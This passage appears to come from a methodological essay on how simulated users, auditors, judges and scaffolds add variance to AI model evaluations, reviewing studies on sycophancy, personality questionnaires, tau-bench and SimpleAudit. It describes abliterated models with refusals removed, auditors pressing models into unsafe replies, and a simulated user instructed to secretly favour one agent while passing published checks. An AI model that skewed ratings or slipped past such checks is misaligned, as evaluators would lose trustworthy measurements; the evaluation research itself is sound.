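A scaffold is part of the target model's side of the conversation, but it enters the formula in the same way as an interlocutor, with σ²(ma)/nₐ in place of σ²(mu)/nᵤ. The sizes of the effects may be quite different, so the ceilings above don't carry over to scaffolds. The interaction with the scaffold can be moved into the signal, because a company can choose one scaffold and sell it with the model. This option isn't usually available for the interaction with users, because a company can't usually choose them.

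### Which models take part

Reliability falls when the models are more alike, as the earlier three-model example showed. In their agent study, Hardy and colleagues point out that today's leading models are close together, so even a good benchmark may rank them unreliably. Adding a few much weaker models would raise the reliability coefficient without making the leading models easier to tell apart.

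The models in a large pool may not be independent draws from a population of models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Many entries were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models, so a count of 4,000 greatly overstates the evidence. The same problem affects a sycophancy test of ten models if six of them are successive versions of one product. Differences linked to model size made up about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores, so a pool that ranges from tiny to huge models will look easy to rank. Information about who contributed an entry explained about 9% of the variance relevant to ranking, more than the model's architecture or type of deployment did.

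A reliability coefficient depends on which models are compared, so evaluators should also publish the error in points. In the earlier example with three models and three interlocutors, the relative error variance was 27.8. The error in the difference between two models is therefore √(2 × 27.8), or about 7.5 points, regardless of which other models are in the table. The 20-point gap between models A and C is well above this error, but a 5-point gap between two versions of one product would be below it. This calculation assumes that closely related models differ in their reactions to an interlocutor as much as unrelated ones do. If they tend to react alike, the error will be smaller.

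### What questionnaires reveal about character

The agent benchmarks measure ability, while many conversational evaluations measure something closer to character, such as a tendency to flatter or defer. Much of the research on whether models have a stable character relies on questionnaires.

The most thorough example is Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, whereas most earlier studies had borrowed personality tests written for people. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. The answers to the 240 questions that asked for agreement or disagreement fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and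 verbosity.

The models' scores on these traits hardly changed between the first 15 runs and the last 15, with a correlation of at least 0.965 for every trait. But each score was an average over 15 runs and at least ten questions, and averaging removes most of the noise. The study varied the model, the question and the run, but it kept the instructions and sampling settings fixed and included no interlocutor, so these correlations show stability across occasions only. The models ranked in an unrelated order on the other 60 questions, which described a situation and offered four possible responses. The average correlation between the two formats was −0.067.

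Contreras then compared the answers with the models' behaviour. Each model responded five times to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. Two of the requests included a short scripted history, but nobody held a live conversation with the models. The correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings averaged 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain a figure that low. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people found it much more guarded. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation, 0.40, and even that was uncertain with 25 models.

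Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar gap using human personality tests. They varied the model, the system prompt, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the wording is) and the run. Training models to follow instructions reduced the variability of their answers on the five standard personality traits by 40%. The researchers then gave 12 such models behavioural tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a sycophancy test in which the model reconsiders a moral dilemma after reading a user's contrary opinion. The sycophancy test used a fixed script, so again there was no conversation partner. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised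 the agreeableness it reported but had weak and inconsistent effects on its sycophancy.

In the PTCBench study, Yu and colleagues repeated the questionnaire in each of six described locations and six described life events, such as divorce and job loss. The answers were stable over five trials when no situation was given, but they shifted when a location was added, by different amounts in different models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to 10 points on openness and extraversion in some locations, while GPT-4o-mini changed much less. The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so part of the shift may come from following that instruction. The study had no interlocutor either.

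Actual dialogue appears in Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*. Two agents talked for ten turns, and a separate AI judge rated the personality that one of them displayed. The researchers varied three instructions to that agent: a personality trait, a role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and an emotional or rational style. They ran 20 dialogues for each combination, 1,080 in English and as many in Japanese. Their effect size, ω² (omega squared), differs from partial η² in that it estimates shares of a single total. These are the rounded percentages for English, where each row compares dialogues that specified the trait with dialogues that specified none:

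| Trait displayed | Assigned trait | Role | Style | Interactions | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31 | 25 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | 9 | 41 | 19 | 24 |
| Extraversion | 21 | 19 | 27 | 8 | 24 |
| Agreeableness | 12 | 7 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Neuroticism | 68 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Telling the agent to sound rational or emotional did far more to make it seem conscientious than telling it to be conscientious. GPT-5.2 generated every dialogue, so the table has no column for the model, and all the variation comes from one set of weights. That variation counts as signal if the evaluation is of a configured agent, and as error if it is of the weights. The role column also combines the effects of the agent's role and its partner's, which can't be separated because one was always the salesperson and the other the customer.

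### The objection that there is no character to measure

These findings support an objection to the whole project of measuring a model's character:

1. A model has a trait such as sycophancy only if something lasting in it makes it behave sycophantically across situations.
2. If models had such traits, those that were more sycophantic in one situation would tend to be more sycophantic in others, and their descriptions of themselves would match what they do.
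3. In fact their behaviour shifts with the prompt, the role and the setting, and their descriptions of themselves predict little.
4. So models have no such traits and only respond to context.
5. An evaluation that ranks models by sycophancy therefore ranks them on something that doesn't exist.

Han and colleagues come close to the fourth step when they call models' behaviour "more contingent on prompt structure and context than on stable traits". They don't take the fifth step, and instead recommend more tests of behaviour.

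The evidence for the third step is weaker than it seems. A model that flatters everyone might still describe itself as frank, which would discredit the questionnaire but wouldn't show that the model lacks a flattering disposition. Shifts between situations don't settle the matter either. Almost everyone talks more quietly in a library than at a party, but some people are louder than others in both. Nagao and colleagues draw on interactionist theories in psychology, which hold that behaviour depends on both a person's dispositions and the situation. On that view, we should expect someone with a personality to behave somewhat differently across situations.

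A change in the order of the models, which is an interaction, would damage the case for traits. Contreras found an interaction between model and question format, and the uneven shifts in PTCBench are another, but both concern answers to questionnaires. The evidence on behaviour is more favourable to traits. In Contreras's study, human raters and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, so the models differed visibly, at least over the 20 requests tested.

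One can also accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, because a universe score is only an average, and an average can exist without an inner trait behind it. An airline, for example, has a punctuality record without having an inner trait of punctuality. If one model flatters users in 30% of conversations and another in 10%, that difference matters to users whatever causes it.

The model effect can be defined as an average over users, but that average is much less useful when differences between models depend heavily on the user. Suppose model A scores 60 for sycophancy with distressed users and 10 with everyone else, while model B scores 30 with both. If 20% of users are distressed, A averages 20 and looks less sycophantic than B. If 60% are distressed, A averages 40 and looks more sycophantic. The ranking depends entirely on the mix of users, so an evaluator has to justify that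 mix to defend the ranking.

Large interactions also weaken predictions about individual users. Suppose two models' universe scores are 7 points apart, and each model's score with a particular user typically differs by 20 points from the score predicted by the model's average and that user's general effect. If these deviations are independent and normally distributed, the model with the higher average will be more sycophantic with only about 60% of users. Testing thousands of users would measure the 7-point gap precisely but would not improve that prediction.

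The reply therefore suffices for a claim about total harm across a known population of users, but not for a claim about how a model will treat a particular person or a group that contributes little to the average. To make the second kind of claim, the evaluator should report separate scores for each kind of user or define a narrower universe.

How serious this is depends on the size of the interactions. In the pooled agent data from Hardy and colleagues, persistent differences between models have a variance of 0.61, and the variances for the interactions of model with benchmark and scaffold add up to 0.70. On one benchmark with one scaffold, how well a model happens to suit those conditions therefore matters about as much as its general ability. The four personality studies don't allow the same comparison for character. Three had no live interlocutor and the fourth had only one model, so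 none could estimate σ²(mu).

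## Effects of simulated users and auditors

To estimate σ²(mu), researchers need several target models that each talk to several interlocutors. Most studies of simulated users instead keep one target model and change the interlocutor. This can show that the interlocutor affects the results, but not whether the effect is the same for every model.

In the score model, an interlocutor can affect a comparison of models through a shift that moves every score equally (u) or an interaction that can change the ranking (mu). The interlocutor's later messages also depend on the target model's replies, so two models that begin with the same simulated user soon face different messages. This dependence can shift all scores equally or change the ranking, which makes it hard to say what counts as the interlocutor's share of the variance.

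### When the interlocutor reacts

In an invented example, a user tells two models about a telepathic pet and then sends a second message. A judge scores each model's second reply for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Model A corrects the user in its first reply, while model B accepts the claim. After a mild second message, A scores 20 and B scores 30. After an insistent one, A scores 50 and B scores 60. One simulated user is always mild, another always insists, and a third insists only if the model has corrected it.

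| | Always mild | Always insistent | Insists only when corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Model B is 10 points more sycophantic than model A whenever both receive the same message. But with the third user, A appears 20 points more sycophantic than B because only A receives the insistent message. Both models average 40 across the three users, so an analysis of variance would show no model effect.

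Model A scores 30 points higher with the third user than with the mild one. An insistent message from the third user caused the increase, but the user wrote it only because model A had corrected them. The interlocutor's share could therefore be defined to include or exclude this increase.

A simulated user or auditor has two effects that an evaluator can measure. The first is the effect of assigning a particular interlocutor. A crossed design estimates this effect, and its meaning is clear however the conversation develops, because the evaluator chose the interlocutor before the target model said anything. The second is the effect of the words the interlocutor used. To measure that, an evaluator has to give different models the same words, with scripted or replayed messages.

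Which of these matters depends on the claim. If real users also insist when a model corrects them, model A will face more pressure after release, and 50 is the right forecast of how it will behave with them. If the insistence comes only from an auditor's instructions to keep trying after a refusal, the extra pressure is an artifact of the test. The 50 then fairly measures whether an auditor can make model A give way, but it is a misleading basis for ranking model A below model B.

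Transcripts are also hard to interpret because the interlocutor reacts to the target model. Gupta and colleagues had Bloom's judge rate how forceful the interlocutor was in tests of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. Conversations with more forceful or manipulative interlocutors did not show more of the bias. But an interlocutor may become forceful because the target model is resisting, just as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Pressure could then increase the bias and still show no correlation with it. A fair test would set the level of pressure before the conversation starts.

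### Swapping the simulated user

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the customer service agent in all 115 retail tasks of τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran each task three times with each customer model.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
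| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The gap between the lowest and highest rates is 8.9 points, about three times its standard error. Once we subtract the noise between runs, the rate for each simulated customer typically differs from the average by a little under 4 points. A program scores τ-bench and the tasks stayed the same, so neither a judge nor a new set of scenarios can explain the gap.

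Its cause is less clear. Sonnet 4.5 may follow the customer's instructions more accurately, in which case other customers' mistakes caused some of the agent's failures. Or Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the published tasks during training and steered the agent towards the expected outcome. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are difficult to separate. They also suggest that results may be steadier when one model plays both parts, as GPT-4o did in the row with the smallest standard deviation, but three runs are too few to support this.

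The experiment had only one agent, so it can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would help every agent by 9 points or some agents more than others.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an AI agent gains from working with a simulated human, who can answer questions, comment on drafts and approve or block actions. Its 397 tasks cover retail, telecoms, air travel, coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 plays the human in the main experiments. To check how much the results depended on that choice, the researchers tried other models in the role on 60 of the tasks, ten from each field, keeping the tasks and the judge the same. Working alone, GPT-4.1 completed 15.0% of these 60 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 8.3%.

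| Agent | Simulated human | Success rate | Gain over working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 26.7% | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.7% | 3.4 |

The human partner helped in all six pairings, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the simulator. That result is fairly easy to get, because in many of the tasks the human has information that the agent needs, and almost any simulator that passes it on will help. The size of the gain was much less stable, ranging from 11.7 to 25.0 points for GPT-4.1. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was a more helpful partner than GPT-4.1 itself, so the differences don't simply follow the simulator's ability.

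Four of the rows form a small crossed design, with two agents and two simulated humans. As the agent, GPT-4.1 outperforms Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.0 points when GPT-4.1 plays the human and by 18.3 points when Claude does. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude as the simulated human raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 3.3 points and lowered Claude's by 10. This suggests an interaction between agent and simulated human, and the benchmark's partial-credit score shows the same pattern. However, the difference between the two gaps amounts to only eight tasks out of 60, and each pairing ran once, so chance could have produced it.

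### The user's character

The instructions given to a simulated user can matter more than which model follows them. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the simulated human and varied only the human's persona, which is part of the scenario. Each field had three personas. In bargaining, they were a cooperative partner, an adversarial hard bargainer and a compromiser who yields easily.

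| Field | Tasks | Gap between best and worst persona (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 27 | 63.0 |
| Research | 30 | 33.4 |
| Coding | 115 | 21.8 |
| Airline | 31 | 6.5 |
| Retail | 94 | 3.7 |
| Telecoms | 100 | 2.6 |

The gaps in the last three fields are small enough to be noise, because the best and worst of three results will differ somewhat even if the persona has no effect. The gaps in bargaining, research and coding are too large to be noise. The human's share of the steps in a conversation changed by at most 4 percentage points between personas, so the effect came mainly from what the human said or when.

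The bargaining figure should be interpreted with some caution. A deal requires both sides to agree, so a simulated user who bargains hard can make the task fail even if the agent negotiates well. Similarly, a score for "calming the user down" would depend directly on how willing the simulated user is to calm down. Tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether it endorses a delusion, are less affected because only the model can give the endorsement, however hard the user presses for it.

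This experiment shows that an evaluator who tests every model with a single cooperative persona and reports a success rate for "users" may be describing a small and unusually easy part of the population. The experiment included only one agent, so it can't show whether persona changes the ranking of models.

### When the interlocutor hides a difference

Bloom provides a clearer example of an interlocutor changing a comparison between models. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could distinguish an ordinary Claude model from a copy whose system prompt gave it a quirk. One quirk, "increasing pep", made the model more energetic and enthusiastic as the conversation went on. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote one set of scenarios and judged every conversation, while four models played the interlocutor. The researchers repeated each experiment three times.

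The average scores of the ordinary and quirky models differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the interlocutor, and by about 6 points with the other interlocutors. This is a statistical interaction, because the size of the difference between the models depended on the interlocutor. A developer who used only GPT-5 as the interlocutor would have concluded that the quirk hardly existed.

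The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 is a poor interlocutor in general, because GPT-5 was playing scenarios that another model had written, and "increasing pep" needs a conversation in which enthusiasm can build. Gupta and colleagues found informally that Opus 4.1 was best at drawing out behaviour in conversation, while GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical environments. If so, there is also an interaction between interlocutor and scenario, and the best interlocutor for testing sycophancy may be a poor choice for testing sabotage.

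Even a single model's settings can affect the results. In the tests of self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models at each of four levels of evaluator reasoning effort. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.38, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.17 between pairs of rankings. Agreement was higher, at 0.63, when they varied conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

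With only four models, a W of 0.38 is statistically indistinguishable from zero agreement. In Bloom, the "evaluator" also writes the scenarios and does the judging, so the interlocutor may cause only part of the change.

### SimpleAudit: targets, auditors and judges together

Of the existing studies, *When No Benchmark Exists* comes closest to a full decomposition. It introduces SimpleAudit, a tool designed for cases like that of a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models without a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. An auditor writes the user's messages, the target model replies for a limited number of turns, and a judge assigns one of five severity levels. SimpleAudit averages the results over all scenarios to give a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

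The six targets were standard and "abliterated" versions of three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Abliteration removes the internal signal that leads a model to refuse requests. Those three sizes and a fourth, with 122 billion parameters, served as auditors and judges. The researchers required the auditor and the judge to be at least as capable as the target, reasoning that a weaker model can't reliably probe or grade a stronger one. They therefore tested the smallest targets with all 16 combinations of auditor and judge, but the largest with only four.

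The study varied the target, auditor and judge, and ran every combination ten times on the same eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law.

The table gives each effect size as partial η², with its approximate share of the total variation in brackets. Partial η² values can't be added together, so the shares are calculated from η² / (1 − η²), which is the ratio of a factor's sum of squares to the leftover sum of squares. For the six targets together, this ratio is about 1.07 for the target, 0.40 for the auditor and 0.33 for the judge. Adding 1 for the leftover variation gives a total of 2.80, so the target's share is 1.07 / 2.80, or 38%.

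| Data | Target | Auditor | Judge | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six targets | 0.52 (38%) | 0.28 (14%) | 0.25 (12%) | (36%) |
| All six, with GPT-5 added as auditor and judge | 0.46 (31%) | 0.39 (24%) | 0.18 (8%) | (37%) |
| Abliterated targets only | 0.77 (60%) | 0.39 (11%) | 0.40 (12%) | (18%) |
| Standard targets only | 0.86 (50%) | 0.73 (23%) | 0.69 (18%) | (8%) |

The target was the largest single source of variation, but it accounted for well under half of the variation when all six targets took part. After GPT-5 joined, the auditor's share was about three-quarters of the target's. These shares are rough, because the capability rule gives the factors unequal and overlapping data, and they are not variance components.

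### Does the target really dominate?

The researchers conclude that the target is the dominant source of variation. It still has the largest effect when standard models are analyzed separately. This mostly answers the objection that the researchers guaranteed the result by including models without refusals, which are bound to score very differently from standard ones. The margin is narrow, however, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.90 for the target and 0.65 to 0.81 for the auditor.

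A more serious problem is the lack of interaction terms, because the study's results suggest that auditors and judges don't affect all targets equally. If they affected standard and abliterated models equally, analysing the two groups separately would increase the leftover share, because the total would no longer include the large difference between the groups. Instead, the leftover share fell from 36% to 18% in one group and 8% in the other, so auditors and judges must have affected the two groups differently. By a rough calculation, that interaction accounts for about a sixth of all the variation, as much as the auditor's own effect.

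The stronger auditor was better at finding failures, but its scores separated standard models from their abliterated copies less well. This is at least partly because a stronger auditor lowers the scores of standard models, while abliterated models already score close to zero and can't fall much further. The study measures separation as the probability that a random run of the standard model scores higher than a random run of its abliterated copy. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, moving from the 35-billion to the 122-billion auditor reduced this probability from 0.97 to 0.89 for the smallest models and from 0.995 to 0.905 for the mid-sized ones.

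The effect was stronger when GPT-5 was the auditor, and the differences between the standard models' scores largely disappeared. The researchers recommend matching the auditor's ability to that of the target models, because a weak auditor applies too little pressure and a strong one makes every model fail.

This advice is sensible for anyone who needs to rank models, but it means choosing the interlocutor partly for the differences it produces, much as one might choose Opus 4.1 for Bloom because it separates quirky models best. An agency that expects determined misuse may be more interested in the result with GPT-5. If every candidate complies with a capable attacker, the agency needs to know that, even though the finding doesn't help it choose between them.

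The selection of models also limits the conclusion. All the targets came from one family, and so did every auditor except GPT-5. The auditor effect in the first row of the table therefore comes mostly from using a larger or smaller version of the same model. Auditors from different developers might differ more, as GPT-5 did, and so might targets. The auditor effect could then be larger or smaller relative to the target effect.

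The scenarios were always the same eight, so the target's share includes any tendency of a model to do well on those eight in particular. A separate comparison in *When No Benchmark Exists* suggests how large this tendency can be. One judge scored the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 on several sets of scenarios. On the four Norwegian sets, Qwen averaged 60 and Gemma 44, a gap of 16 points. On the three English sets, Qwen averaged 84 and Gemma 22, a gap of 62. The sets differed in subject as well as language.

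The auditor's influence may also depend on the tool. The researchers repeated the test with Petri, using two auditors and the same Norwegian scenarios. On Petri's "concerning" dimension, partial η² was 0.81 for the target among standard models and at most 0.16 for the auditor or judge in any subset. On its "admirable" dimension, the auditor had almost no effect, but partial η² was slightly higher for the judge (0.26) than for the target (0.20). The researchers could not determine why the two tools gave different results, so the size of the auditor's effect in SimpleAudit is not a safe guide to its size in other tests.

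### How stable were the reruns?

The researchers report that ten runs are enough to bring a SimpleAudit score to within about a point. For standard models, a single run's score was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. Scores for abliterated models settled faster and were less than 2 points from the ten-run average after three runs.

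But those nine runs were among the ten that made up the reference average, so the two averages were bound to be close. For ten independent noisy scores, the typical distance between the average of k scores and the average of all ten is proportional to √(1/k − 1/10), which falls by a factor of 9.0 as k rises from 1 to 9. The reported distance fell by a factor of 9.2, so the curve shows little beyond what this formula predicts.

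The spread of single runs is more informative. A typical distance of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the standard error is about 3.5 points for a ten-run average and about 5 points for the difference between two models. The researchers say their comparisons involve differences of 5 to 20 points, and the smallest of these would be hard to distinguish from noise in the eight-scenario test. Their later comparison of two model families used 36 scenarios, and its runs varied about half as much.

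None of these reruns changed the auditor, so they can't show how much a model's score varies between auditors.

### A simulated user with a favourite

The most damaging interaction is one that affects a single model, because it looks exactly like a real difference in quality. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created one. They started with real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as web apps, games and design files. They then gave GPT-5.6 Terra a profile of each person and had it repeat that person's session with a new agent.

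In one version of the experiment, the simulated user had instructions to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. Each agent's score was based on the simulated user's reactions. Acceptances and decisions to end the session raised the score, while corrections and rejections lowered it. The simulated user was therefore also partly a rater, so its bias could affect the score directly.

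The favouritism shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but four published sets of checks for simulated users failed to detect it. These checks measure things like whether the user writes like a person, stays in character and sticks to the original task, all of which a biased user can do. Some of the checks even gave better overall scores to simulated users told to approve broken work.

Zhou and colleagues detected the bias with their own check, which compares the ranking of agents from simulated users with an independent reference ranking. When all the conversations with the favoured agents were biased, the check had a 0.99 probability of correctly ordering a random pair of one biased and one unbiased set of conversations. The probability fell to 0.69 when a quarter of those conversations were biased, and to 0.55, barely better than guessing, when a tenth were. The check also requires a trustworthy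 reference ranking, which evaluators of new models usually don't have.

Because the favouritism was an instruction, the experiment doesn't show how often simulated users favour an agent unprompted. In the small crossed comparison by Wu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with Claude playing the human than with GPT-4.1 in that role, which gives no sign that Claude is kinder to agents built on itself. Scoring by a separate program or judge would block some of the bias. In τ-bench, for example, an agent that gives the wrong refund fails even if the simulated customer happily accepts it.

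Without any such instruction, a simulated user can also approve results so readily that its feedback doesn't distinguish between agents. Zhou and colleagues describe two sessions in which the user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, while the other only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", which hid the difference between the agents, much as an overly strong auditor hides differences between models by making them all fail.

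An evaluator can check whether a simulated user favours particular agents by running the same agents with a second simulated user. Suppose agents A, B and C score 80, 60 and 50 with one user and 55, 60 and 50 with another. The 25-point drop for A alone could mean that the first user inflates A's score or that the second lowers it. A third user would help to distinguish these explanations, provided that it doesn't share the others' biases. Three simulated users built on the same model might agree only because they share a bias towards the same agent.

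## Effects of human conversation partners

The interlocutors compared so far were all AI models. A released chatbot talks to people, who differ in dialect, patience and how much they type. An evaluator who wants to generalize results to these users needs to know how much scores vary among people talking to the same model, and whether simulated users vary in the same way.

### One agent, many customers

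Besides swapping simulated customers on τ-bench, which changed one agent's success rate by 9 points, Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of 18 retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions and asked participants to write as they normally would.

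The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of the White speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the Black speakers' tasks. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because race and dialect varied together, the study can't show whether the wording of the messages caused the gap.

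The researchers found no significant differences between countries. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. But with about 160 conversations per group, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so they could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points.

The dialect gap is large for the people affected, but it explains only roughly 1% of the variance in single outcomes. Each group's success rate is 5.6 percentage points from the midpoint between them, a squared deviation of about 0.003, whereas a single pass-or-fail result at these success rates has a variance of about 0.25. A benchmark that tests only one group will still give the wrong success rate for the other, however many tasks it includes.

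Individuals may differ much more than groups do. Each person completed four tasks, so the data could be used to estimate how much individuals differ, but the published analysis only corrects for repeated measurements of the same participant. The study used only one agent, so it can't estimate σ²(mu), the variance due to the interaction between model and user.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the human mistakes may come from role play, since a participant can easily misread an instruction about someone else's purchase. A real customer returning a garden hose is unlikely to forget which one they wanted. Success rates might therefore vary more among participants than among real customers.

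The researchers tested how well the simulated customer predicted the human results by grouping the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. There were six levels, from never to always, with three tasks in each. They then averaged the gaps between the human and simulated success rates across the levels. For US participants, this calibration error was 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer, 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulator, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time.

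Part of this error comes from the sorting. A task that fails all five runs may have failed by chance, and would probably do better in a sixth run with the same simulator. If each task had the same chance of success with people as with the simulator, and all chances from 0 to 100% were equally common, the calibration error would still be almost 9 points. This is only a rough guide because the true distribution is unknown, but it suggests that the 15.1-point error overstates the simulator's faults.

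### Simulated users who are too easy and too alike

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, by a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who studied simulated users with a favourite agent. In it, 451 people in the US covered all 165 τ-bench tasks, three people per task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

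Their transcripts suggest a reason. In one task, the agent asked a customer for a name and postcode. The participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave other details only when asked and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number and finished in three turns. Across the tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

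The researchers summarize human-likeness in an index from 0 to 100 that averages six comparisons: style, how the customer gives out information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of participants compared with each other scored 92.7.

This index mostly compares averages, such as the percentage of messages that are polite. A simulator that behaved like the average customer in every conversation could score well while reproducing none of the differences between customers. The study also can't show how large those differences are, because its 451 people held only 495 conversations. Nearly everyone held just one, so a person's usual effect on the agent can't be separated from what happened on that occasion.

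A simulator can therefore mislead an evaluator about the average, by being too cooperative, and about the variance, by being too uniform. In an invented example, the differences between models have a variance of 50. With real users, the interaction between model and user, including noise, has a variance of 200. Simulated users produce effects only half as large in points, which makes the variance 50. With ten users per model, the generalizability coefficient is

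Real users: 50 / (50 + 200/10) = 0.71

Simulated users: 50 / (50 + 50/10) = 0.91

An evaluator who ran the G-study on simulated users would report a coefficient of 0.91 and conclude that ten users are enough, but reaching the same coefficient with real people would take forty. If the simulated users also lower every model's sycophancy score by 10 points, adding more of them will make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

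No study has yet compared the variance of scores among people with the variance among simulated users. The existing evidence is about behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe how users behaved in 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations. They gave the same goals to 24 simulators, sorted all the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often each cluster occurred. On their measure, where 0 means identical, two sets of real coding users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. The simulators missed common human behaviours and produced behaviours that are rare in people to about the same degree, so they were not simply too uniform.

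Mehri and colleagues also found that most of the simulators behaved similarly. An evaluator who swaps one simulator for another may therefore see little change in the scores and wrongly conclude that users hardly affect them. Pairing two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than using either alone.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. Their framework, realsim, compares about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on eight dimensions, including feedback, emotion and spelling errors. The conversations cover 16 fields, from travel planning to mental health. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback.

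In both comparisons, the real users had talked to earlier chatbots, while the simulated users talked to newer ones (GPT-4o-mini in realsim and Qwen3.5 in the study by Mehri and colleagues). Some of the extra praise may therefore reflect better answers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people and simulators the same agent.

Asking a simulator to be more varied or more human has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people do, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In realsim, giving simulators a persona suited to the task made their personal disclosures less realistic for all three models tested. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a name and city from each of three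 countries, calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

Training a user simulator on real users' messages makes its conversations more varied. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 conversations to write the user's side. In simulated maths and coding conversations, the variance in the number of turns was 2.8 with UserLM-8b and 0.6 with GPT-4o as the user. The assistant scored 57.4% with UserLM-8b and 74.6% with GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues attribute the lower score to greater realism, but UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the information needed for the task. On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave UserLM-8b an index of 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. A simulator can add variance by making mistakes that people wouldn't make, so high variance alone doesn't show that it represents real users.

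### When the user is also the rater

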